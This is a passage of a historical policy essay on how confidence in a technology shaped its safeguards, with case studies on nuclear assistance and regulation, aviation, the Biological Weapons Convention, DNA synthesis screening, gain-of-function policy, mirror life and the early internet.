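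Miller argues that nuclear power stations attract attention and create dependence. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time when the country had a power reactor built or under construction, and 52% of the time when it did not. But they overestimated the programme 48% of the time for countries with reactors, compared with 15% for the others, so a reactor mostly made analysts more suspicious and not much more accurate. Countries seeking weapons were also more likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had an energy programme (29% compared with 9%).

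Nuclear assistance has been linked to the pursuit of weapons even when it came from the IAEA, the organisation responsible for inspection. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the agency's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that countries receiving help with the fuel cycle, which includes producing fuel and processing it after use, were more likely to pursue weapons. Most of the agency's other help, in fields such as medicine and farming, has little to do with weapons.

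### The treaty bargain

Defenders of Atoms for Peace argue that sharing nuclear technology persuaded countries to accept controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but asks all others to forgo them and admit inspectors. In return, the others receive what the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes as a system of rewards and benefits, including cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. Without these benefits, many governments would have had little reason to sign. They could still have built reactors, because the basic science was widely known and several countries were willing to sell the equipment, but nobody would have had the right to inspect them.

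The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed stricter controls than the agreements of the 1950s. A country that joins the treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, wherever it came from. India had received a reactor under a promise that covered only that reactor, and never had to open the rest of its programme to inspectors.

Sweden shows how dependence on American supplies could restrain a country that had considered a bomb. In the late 1940s, it planned an energy programme that would produce plutonium for weapons as a side effect. By the early 1960s, its reactors depended on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. Swedish officials then found that the most economical reactors would need American fuel and come with American inspections. Miller concludes that this dependence was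 a significant reason, though not the only one, that Sweden never built a bomb. In Taiwan, officials discussing American demands in 1977 mostly agreed that they had to give in, because they expected nuclear power to supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

Critics reply that governments that want a bomb can use the same promise to disguise their aims. The treaty guarantees its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Iran used this guarantee to defend its enrichment programme. Trager reports that most scholars and policymakers want some system to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but disagree about whether the existing one has done more harm than good. This is hard to settle because nobody can observe how many countries would have built weapons if the United States had not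 shared its technology.

Even if the bargain worked, its success is poor evidence that trust in other countries was justified. Miller says the link between power stations and weapons is weak largely because people feared it and worked to prevent it, and calls their prediction partly "a self-defeating prophecy". If officials had been less worried, they might have watched their customers less closely and made fewer threats.

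### How much of the weakness came from confidence

Confidence that the technology would be used well probably mattered most in the case of CIRUS, the research reactor Canada supplied to India. Canada accepted only a promise of peaceful use from a government it had reason to trust, and demanded much more from South Korea after that promise failed. But India opposed inspection and Canada risked losing the agreement, which could also explain the weak terms.

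Comparing Sweden and India helps to separate the effect of trust from that of leverage. Both received American heavy water and had promised peaceful use, but Sweden needed continuing American supplies, while India could make its own fuel for the CIRUS reactor. The promise seems to have mattered most when the supplier could punish a country for breaking it. American officials who expected trade to give them influence were therefore partly right, but they wrongly expected it to work equally well everywhere.

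Events after 1974 are the strongest reason not to blame weak controls mostly on confidence. Nobody in Washington could then assume that India would use its technology only as the United States wished. The United States sanctioned both India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but waived the sanctions when they conflicted with other foreign policy aims. If Cold War priorities weakened controls even after trust had gone, they probably also explain much of the weakness in the 1950s, when officials already knew that reactors could help countries build bombs.

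## Aviation and nuclear power under agencies that promoted and regulated them

While the United States was supplying reactors to other countries, it was opening nuclear technology to private companies at home. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both developing the new industry and keeping it safe. The federal government had held both responsibilities in aviation since 1926. People in both industries expected their technology to do a great deal of good. But aviation companies asked for safety rules, while the AEC and the nuclear companies worried about having too many.

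### Why aviation companies wanted rules

In the early 1920s, American pilots needed no federal licence, and nobody had to certify that an aircraft was fit to fly. Many pilots were barnstormers, who toured the country performing stunts and selling short rides. The industry's *Aircraft Year Book* attributed 66% of fatal accidents in 1924 to barnstormers. Their crashes could drive customers away from careful companies, because most passengers couldn't tell a safe operator from a dangerous one.

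Companies with money in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards, according to *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a history by today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Another FAA history adds that industry leaders thought the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents.

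Optimism about the benefits gave these companies a reason to want oversight, because the more they expected to earn from passengers, the more they stood to lose if people were too frightened to fly. WTOP's *America 250* reports a view that trust, more than faster planes or bigger airports, was the turning point for commercial aviation. The companies probably had other motives besides safety. The same law committed the government to running navigation aids, which helped airlines at public expense, and licensing would remove some of their cheapest competitors.

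The 1926 act also made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for fostering air commerce, so the regulator was a promoter from the start. Congress gave the FAA both roles in 1958. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts that critics attacked this dual mandate after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996. That October, the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* removed promotion of the airline industry from the FAA's duties, according to Vote Smart's summary for voters, *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*. The legislators who settled the final text said they did not intend to change how the FAA worked.

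Commercial flying became much safer between 1926 and 1996, while its regulator also promoted it. Promoting an industry therefore doesn't always ruin an agency's safety work. In aviation the two duties often led to the same decision, because crashes drove customers away.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Nuclear power had fewer eager investors because companies saw little prospect of quick profits. American leaders still wanted them to build quickly, fearing that the Soviet Union or Britain would overtake the United States in civilian reactors. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history by the agency that later took over nuclear regulation, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) considered growth more urgent than safety, but not more important. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby warned that nuclear power might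 be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

A 1956 decision shows how this urgency combined with confidence. A group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts found too little information to be sure that the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The commissioners voted three to one to issue a construction permit anyway, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the reactor.

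Commissioner Harold Vance explained during the discussion that waiting for better evidence might delay a very important programme, and that the majority thought the chances of answering the safety questions were very good. They took the risk to avoid delay, and their confidence made it seem acceptable. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but the accident did not seriously harm the public.

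Companies were less confident when their own money was at stake. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage per reactor, far more than any other industry could get, but a serious accident might cost much more than that. In 1957, a General Electric manager told Congress that the company would stop work on the Dresden reactor in Illinois unless the government provided further insurance. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said the utility would finish its plant near New York City but would not load the fuel without that insurance.

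Industry leaders considered a disastrous reactor accident very unlikely, but they would not risk their companies on that judgment. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957, which added $500 million of government insurance and capped the owners' liability. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily, to keep the government's commitment from being unlimited. Under the act, victims could expect some compensation, but reactor owners would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. In terms of Gordon and Loeb's model, the act reduced the loss that an owner would count without reducing the loss to society.

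The AEC lost much of its credibility over emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to flood a reactor with water if a pipe breaks. In small tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the simulated core. The equipment differed greatly from a real reactor, with a core 9 inches long instead of 144. AEC officials took the results seriously enough to write new rules, but they feared that the public would see the problem too, so they tried to hide the results from the public and even from the agency's oversight committee in Congress.

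In 1974, Congress divided the AEC into a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics had long argued that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. President Richard Nixon also hoped the split would speed up reactor licensing during the energy crisis.

### Relying on the price of uranium

The AEC also had to decide how private companies should protect enriched uranium and plutonium from theft. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, later found that in 1955 the AEC had considered requiring physical security and strict accounting, and had decided against both (GAO 1967). The AEC expected the companies, as "prudent businessmen", to guard the material because it was valuable and they would have to pay for any loss. It also expected severe criminal penalties to deter thieves.

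This confidence rested more on the companies' self-interest than on their goodwill. The policy could have worked even with selfish owners if the material's price had reflected its danger, but the price was far too low. GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material*, which has data to June 1973, reports the AEC's estimate that skilled people could make a crude weapon from about 6 kilograms of plutonium or 17 kilograms of uranium. At the report's prices, the plutonium was worth about $60,000 and the uranium at most about $225,000.

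Under Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit, a company that counted only the plutonium's price as its loss would spend at most $22,000 to prevent the theft of enough for a bomb, even if theft was otherwise certain. The people living where the bomb exploded would bear almost all of the harm. The criminal penalties did little to make companies take that harm into account, because they applied to people who broke the law wilfully and gave a careless company little reason to repair its fence.

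The policy failed at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) in Apollo, Pennsylvania, which made uranium products for reactors. In the spring of 1965, as the company prepared to close out a large contract, it could not account for a significant quantity of enriched uranium. By the end of 1966 it had reported total losses of about 260 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, or 1.2% of all it had received. Some of the work was so dusty that a good deal of uranium may have gone to waste, and the plant also handled uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb. The AEC found no evidence of theft but could not rule it out, and GAO could not trace the missing material because NUMEC's records were too poor.

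AEC inspectors had repeatedly found fault with those records. In keeping with the 1955 policy, they mostly responded with encouragement and suggestions, although GAO thought stationing an inspector at the plant would have been appropriate. In May 1966, the AEC decided to change the policy. In January 1967, it approved rules requiring certain companies to write down their accounting procedures and count their material at least once a year.

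The AEC's rules on physical protection, such as guards and fences, took longer and came into effect in July 1970. By 1973 its protection requirements covered 95 of the 592 organisations authorised to hold the material, and the rest held small amounts or less dangerous kinds. GAO reviewed three plants and found the protection inadequate at two. At one of them, the fence had broken locks and holes big enough for a person to get through, and guards did not vary the times or routes of their patrols.

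By then the AEC no longer assumed that the material's value would protect it. One of its commissioners had warned in 1969 that a successful theft could create a black market, and an internal study had recommended improvements in 1971, which the agency was slow to make. Cost also mattered. *Nuclear safeguards* (Higinbotham, 1969) described the task as preventing loss and theft at a reasonable price and "without interfering unnecessarily with free enterprise".

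Fear of terrorism grew after the murder of Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics, and outside experts then added to the pressure for tighter nuclear security. *Nuclear theft* (1974), by Willrich, a lawyer, and Taylor, a former bomb designer, examined the danger that criminals or terrorists might steal material for a weapon. The same year, consultants led by David Rosenbaum told the AEC that even its newly strengthened rules were inadequate. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC, and then the NRC, substantially tightened security at plants and during transport.

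The order of events supports the claim that confidence reduces safeguards. The AEC required little while it trusted the companies' incentives, and began to require more after NUMEC's losses undermined that trust. The warnings of 1974 sped up a change that had begun in 1966. The industry's growth would probably have led to somewhat tighter safeguards anyway, since the AEC expected the country to need more than a million kilograms of the material a year by 1980.

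The criminal penalties also proved weaker than the AEC had supposed. In January 1979, a temporary employee at a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, took 140 pounds of slightly enriched uranium and demanded $100,000 for its return. Wolf reports in *Cornerback Security* (1981) that prosecutors charged the thief with extortion instead of nuclear theft, largely because extortion carried a longer sentence. The court imposed a 15-year sentence, five years more than the practical maximum for nuclear theft.

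### Confidence in the plants at Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Separating regulation from promotion did not end overconfidence. The NRC and the industry considered a severe reactor accident almost unbelievable until March 1979, when about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted. They had expected the most likely cause of such an accident to be a break in a large pipe. Instead, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle.

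Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. As in the experiments on near misses, people had learned little from events that ended well. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to review how plants were performing and stationed at least two inspectors at each site.

The NRC's critics found the same fault in its security plans. According to the Committee to Bridge the Gap's *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret*, before the September 2001 terrorist attacks the agency assumed that attackers would come as a single team of three, with no weapon more sophisticated than an automatic rifle.

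In Japan, confidence that nuclear plants were safe discouraged precautions more directly. In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

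The commission found that the regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had firmly committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe. A new precaution would have suggested that the existing plants were not safe enough. TEPCO opposed new rules because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Some officials may have sincerely believed the plants were safe, but the belief was also convenient, and it is hard to know how many would have held it otherwise.

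### Why the two industries behaved differently

Aviation's failures were public and fairly frequent. A crash killed paying passengers, often along with the pilot, and frightened other customers away. Investigators could learn from each crash, and travellers who didn't trust aircraft could take the train.

Severe reactor accidents were too rare for anyone to learn much about the risk from experience. Suppose that 14 reactors, the number operating or under construction in the United States in 1962, each ran for ten years. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident every year, there would be an 87% chance of no accident. If the risk were ten times lower, that chance would be about 99%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence about which figure was right. A theft of nuclear material may be harder to notice than an accident, since a company with poor records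 might not know that anything was missing.

People at risk from a reactor also had less influence over its owner than passengers had over an airline. Neighbours bore much of the danger whether or not they used the plant's electricity, and households could not choose which power station supplied them.

Neighbours and environmental groups gained influence once they could delay construction. In the 1960s, utilities resisted paying for equipment to cool the warm water their plants released into rivers and lakes, where it could harm fish. By 1971, most new plants on inland waters included cooling systems. Walker and Wellock explain that lawsuits, delays and damage to the utilities' reputations had come to cost more than the equipment, which gave utilities a reason to install it even if they were no more worried about the fish.

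### Whether fear led to too much regulation

Some supporters of nuclear power argue that fear later caused over-regulation. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* treats the growing regulatory burden as the most important reason for the industry's decline. It reports that opponents challenged 73% of the licence applications filed between 1970 and 1972.

The history of radiation limits provides some of the best evidence for this view. In 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory funded by the AEC, estimated that there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year if every American received the permitted dose. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation experts thought they greatly overstated the danger, and the AEC replied that the whole country could not receive a dose calculated for someone standing at a plant's boundary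 all year. In June 1971, the AEC nevertheless proposed cutting permitted releases about 100-fold, partly to reassure the public and weaken its critics' case. Radiation specialists and the industry objected.

Meeting the new limits may have cost less than a 100-fold cut suggests. In 1968, most plants released less than 1% of the radioactive gas and less than 3% of the radioactive liquid they were allowed, so many were probably already close to complying with the new limits.

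Utilities also complained about delays. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. But the licensing and inspection workload had grown by about 600%, while staff had grown by only half. Companies were also proposing reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when they had experience only with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. The larger reactors raised new safety questions, including whether the containment building could withstand a meltdown.

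As of 1986, American utilities had not ordered a new reactor since 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. The rules that followed the accident therefore cannot have started the decline, though earlier rules may have contributed to it. The Heritage Foundation also mentions rising interest rates, recession and the oil crisis. The NRC continued to license reactors that companies had already begun, and allowed more than 40 to operate at full power in the nine years after August 1980.

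The complaint is more persuasive if strict nuclear rules led utilities to burn coal instead. Air pollution from coal harms people even when plants run normally, so a rule can make reactors safer and still leave the public worse off. Showing that this happened would require comparing the accidents and radiation the rules prevented with the pollution from coal plants used in place of reactors.

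## Biological research and the treaty without inspections

IAEA inspectors check civil nuclear plants, but no international agency checks laboratories for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. By 2021, 183 countries had joined, but the treaty gives them no way to verify that the others comply.

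### Why the convention has no verification

Governments had usually discussed biological and chemical weapons together. According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons first and presented a draft treaty in July 1969. That November, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes growing public criticism of the American programme during the Vietnam War. It also says that the biologist Matthew Meselson had given Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger studies showing that the weapons carried high risks and were of limited use to the United States.

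This low opinion of the weapons may help explain why the United States accepted a treaty it could not verify. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a planner who expects a breach to cost little will spend little on preventing it, however likely it is. Similarly, officials who thought a secret Soviet stock of germs would add little to the danger from Soviet nuclear weapons had less reason to insist on inspection. They were confident that the weapons had little military value, not that the Soviet Union had good intentions. They could hold this view without thinking the weapons harmless, and Nixon himself warned that they could cause global epidemics.

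The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty, arguing that it might intensify the chemical arms race. It suddenly changed its position on 30 March 1971, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. But it would support only a treaty without the verification provisions, and the United States and Britain dropped those provisions to get Soviet agreement. The two superpowers presented identical drafts that August. Under the final text, a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

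*Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (Pandora Report, 2025) says that the United States and the Soviet Union each suspected the other of secretly continuing to develop biological weapons, and that this rivalry kept intrusive inspections out of the treaty. The United States also resisted limits on its own defensive research. Distrust made both governments want to inspect the other's laboratories while keeping foreigners out of their own.

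Inspection would also have been difficult. A laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine as to make a weapon. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing, but bacteria multiply, so a country can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States considers a treaty verifiable only if it can detect a violation with high confidence before the violation becomes a serious military threat. No inspection system for biology was likely to meet that standard.

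The Soviet refusal was the immediate reason for leaving verification out. Doubts about the weapons' usefulness and about inspection probably made it easier for the United States and Britain to give way.

### The secret Soviet programme

After signing the convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines.

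Anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979, killing more than sixty people. Soviet officials denied any connection with weapons. EBSCO's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972* reports that other countries suspected an accident at a biological research facility but could not investigate fully without compulsory inspections. The Soviet biological weapons programme became much better known abroad after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

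Nixon's advisers may have been right that biological weapons were of little use to the United States, but Soviet leaders evidently thought they were worth having. If they also believed the Americans were cheating, inspections of American laboratories might have removed one of their reasons for continuing. Weak verification may therefore have encouraged cheating as well as making it harder to detect.

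### Why the United States rejected inspections in 2001

In 1995, members of the convention began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement to strengthen it. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) adds that the Americans also ruled out further efforts to negotiate such an agreement.

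Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, objected that the draft would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). He did not argue that other countries could be trusted. The United States expected the inspections to miss cheats while exposing the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. West Germany and Japan had raised a similar objection to nuclear inspections around 1970.

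Supporters thought the United States was judging the protocol by the wrong standard. The Arms Control Association points out that nobody had intended it to detect every violation with high confidence. Even imperfect inspections can make a long programme hard to hide. Suppose inspections have a 20% chance of exposing a secret programme each year, independent of other years. Over ten years, the chance of exposure is about 89%. The example is too optimistic if inspectors never visit the right buildings, as happened in Iraq. Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the text of testimony to Congress that month, appeared with an account of the opposing view of Leonard, a former ambassador. He thought the protocol would make the United States safer despite its clear imperfections.

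Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the American decision made little difference because the talks would have failed anyway, since some participating countries wanted to weaken the convention. More than twenty years later, the convention still had no inspectors. Dando and Whitby (2025) thought it was unlikely to be strengthened quickly, and that an effective convention would probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

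### What the Asilomar scientists left out

In 1973, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues soon called for an international pause in this research. Russo writes in *Reconsidering Asilomar* that they feared the technology could be dangerous if people mishandled it.

About 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that researchers were excited about possible discoveries and new drugs, such as insulin made by engineered bacteria, but terrified that they might create a disease by accident. The attendees agreed that every experiment should include measures to keep organisms from escaping, with stricter measures for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes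 of Health, the main funder of this research, issued guidelines in 1976.

The scientists at Asilomar expected great benefits from their work and still stopped it while they wrote rules, which is evidence that hopeful people don't always neglect safeguards. But their rules protected the public almost exclusively against accidents. Containment rules depend on researchers wanting to keep an organism inside the laboratory, so they do little to stop someone who plans to take it out or a government that wants it as a weapon.

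The Asilomar organisers knew that many participants were worried about biological warfare. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers kept it off the agenda because they expected alarm and overreaction, and justified this by saying that the convention already covered it. A statement accompanying the final declaration mentioned the subject only weakly. The Soviet Union, which sent three scientists to the meeting, was secretly planning weapons work with the technique discussed there.

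People can therefore be confident about some of a technology's risks and not others. The scientists at Asilomar doubted that they could avoid mistakes, but they wrote containment rules on the assumption that researchers had good intentions. They left deliberate misuse to a treaty that nobody could enforce, so neither the rules nor the treaty did much to prevent it.

However, the organisers may have been less confident than the rules suggest. They also had political reasons to keep the discussion narrow. Michigan Public (2025) recounts that lawyers at the meeting warned that others would step in if the scientists did not take the lead. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in *Spineless again* by the campaign group Biosafety Now, says that the meeting was designed to support an earlier decision in favour of voluntary safety controls, so the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical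 uses. The scientists also had more control over accidents in their own laboratories than over the Soviet military.

Biological weapons had been left out of the original meeting, but they were part of one of the five themes at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books article *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

### Deliberate misuse after 2001

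In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone the government had trusted with anthrax in order to protect the public.

Another warning came in 2002, when researchers in New York made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that specialists were not surprised, since scientists had known for about twenty years that this was possible. The experiment changed the policy debate because it showed that locking up existing viruses would not be enough. One of the researchers called the experiment a warning about terrorism.

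In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published a report on how to prevent the misuse of biological research. The report identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved special attention, including those that would make a disease spread more easily or make a vaccine ineffective. It recommended reviewing such experiments before they began, building on the existing system for reviewing the risk of accidents in recombinant DNA research. The government created a national biosecurity advisory board the same year but did not make such reviews a general requirement.

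The lack of early review caused trouble in 2011, after two research teams, one Dutch and one American, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The teams said their work would help people recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Critics feared an accident, and deliberate use by someone who read the papers. The advisory board recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and in January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work.

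That March, the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in full. The government also issued a policy for identifying potentially dangerous research that it funded. The viruses already existed, so withholding the details could have hindered anyone trying to copy the work but could not have removed the risk of an accident.

### Who may buy synthetic DNA

Researchers can order custom-made DNA from companies. Screening an order means checking whether the requested sequence resembles one from a dangerous germ or one that encodes a toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This lets the supplier refuse a suspicious order before the DNA can be misused.

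Some companies began voluntarily screening DNA orders around the time of the anthrax letters. But in 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA, which was delivered to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues say that many suppliers at the time screened orders only sometimes or not at all. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to agree on security practices, partly because they wanted a good system in place before anything bad happened. They also wanted to influence the rules. A 2004 law against making smallpox had defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered a harmless relative used as a vaccine.

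Cost threatened to weaken voluntary screening, because DNA was becoming cheaper while a human expert still had to look into each suspicious match. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the proposal within months, after critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did. The pressure to weaken screening came from cost and did not depend on greater trust in customers.

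The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and did not finalise a revision until 2023. A 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within about three months. They finished on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new American policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These must:

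- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA;
- verify their customers and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will test the screening systems, whereas suppliers previously vouched for their own. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

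The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Suppliers that want their business have a strong reason to get certified, but those with only private customers do not. A buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't vet its customers.

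Many DNA suppliers want a law that covers everyone, much as aviation companies wanted federal rules in the 1920s. Gammack, who runs one of these suppliers, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly and delays some orders, so a firm that skips it may win the business. One careless firm could also discredit the rest. These suppliers see great benefits in synthetic DNA and may think well of nearly all their customers, yet they still support rules. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening.

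Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The count includes reports and unsuccessful bills, so it is a better measure of attention to screening than of protection. The European Union has proposed but not adopted compulsory screening, with fines for suppliers of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Britain has voluntary guidance, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

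### American policy on high-risk research

The American government has also become stricter about which experiments it funds. On 20 July 2026, it issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (United States Government, 2026). This means work that makes a germ or toxin more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. The policy replaced the rules that had developed since the H5N1 dispute.

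Research that only might have such a result can still receive funding if an independent body reviews it and recommends it. Researchers still assess their own work first, and must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, but the government no longer has to rely on their judgment alone. The reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal falls into neither category, and a false statement can make a researcher or institution ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. The policy also bars funding for research in certain foreign countries and requires proof of adequate oversight in others.

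The policy combines oversight of uncertain cases with restriction of the most dangerous ones. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports the objection that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If the banned work would have led to a vaccine, the restriction could lead to deaths. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but scientists often cannot tell in advance which basic research will lead to such products.

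### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. Individual mirror molecules already have medical uses, partly because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system does not recognise them. A whole bacterium with those properties could be very hard to stop.

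In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had once regarded such organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after their own analysis. The group published a 299-page technical report with the warning and estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four leaders of a US government-funded project on mirror cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

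These researchers avoided the gap that Asilomar left. A mirror bacterium might spread whether someone released it deliberately or by accident, so trusting its makers would be little comfort. Not making one protects against both. The scientists who had hoped to build one also knew the most about it, and they gave up the goal after studying the danger.

Restraint was unusually easy, however. An opinion piece in Mint attributes it to five conditions: agreement that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial investment, a small research community, no government racing to be first, and pioneers willing to abandon their own work. One successful case cannot show that all five are necessary, but a company that had already spent a billion dollars on mirror bacteria would probably have been harder to persuade.

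The field has kept to the pause so far, but Ireland (2026) cautions in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that preventing mirror life is harder than the wide agreement against it suggests. The funding ban in the American policy of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms. A privately funded laboratory could still try to make one, and the policy states that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation.

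## The early internet and the control of encryption

Unlike the scientists who gave up mirror life before anyone had made it, the internet's designers had a working network for years before strangers could do much harm with it. They had to decide during those years how much protection to build in. Their network grew out of ARPANET, which the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), set up in 1969 to link universities and military sites.

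### What the designers ranked first

Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, explained what the designers had wanted. Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been responsible for the internet's architecture since 1981. The main aim was to connect existing networks. Seven further goals followed, in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when parts of the network fail.
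2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It works with many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a computer takes little effort.
7. Managers can account for the resources people use.

Security is not on the list. In comments added in 2013, Clark said that the first goal could count as a kind of security, but that the 1988 text contains no hint that someone might cause a failure on purpose. He found the omission odd and could no longer work out what the designers had been thinking. When he drew up a list for a new internet around 2008, he put security first.

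The designers wanted the network to survive failures, so they relied on the computers at its edges. The internet splits messages into packets and sends each one separately, so something has to keep track of which packets have arrived. If machines in the middle did this, losing one of them could cut off a conversation. The designers gave the job to the two communicating computers, so the record disappears only if one of them fails.

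The early internet had few ways to control a computer that misbehaved. According to Clark, the designers tolerated this problem because the early experiments involved only a few versions of the software, which they could control. They relied on the machines to work properly, which is different from judging the owners to be honest.

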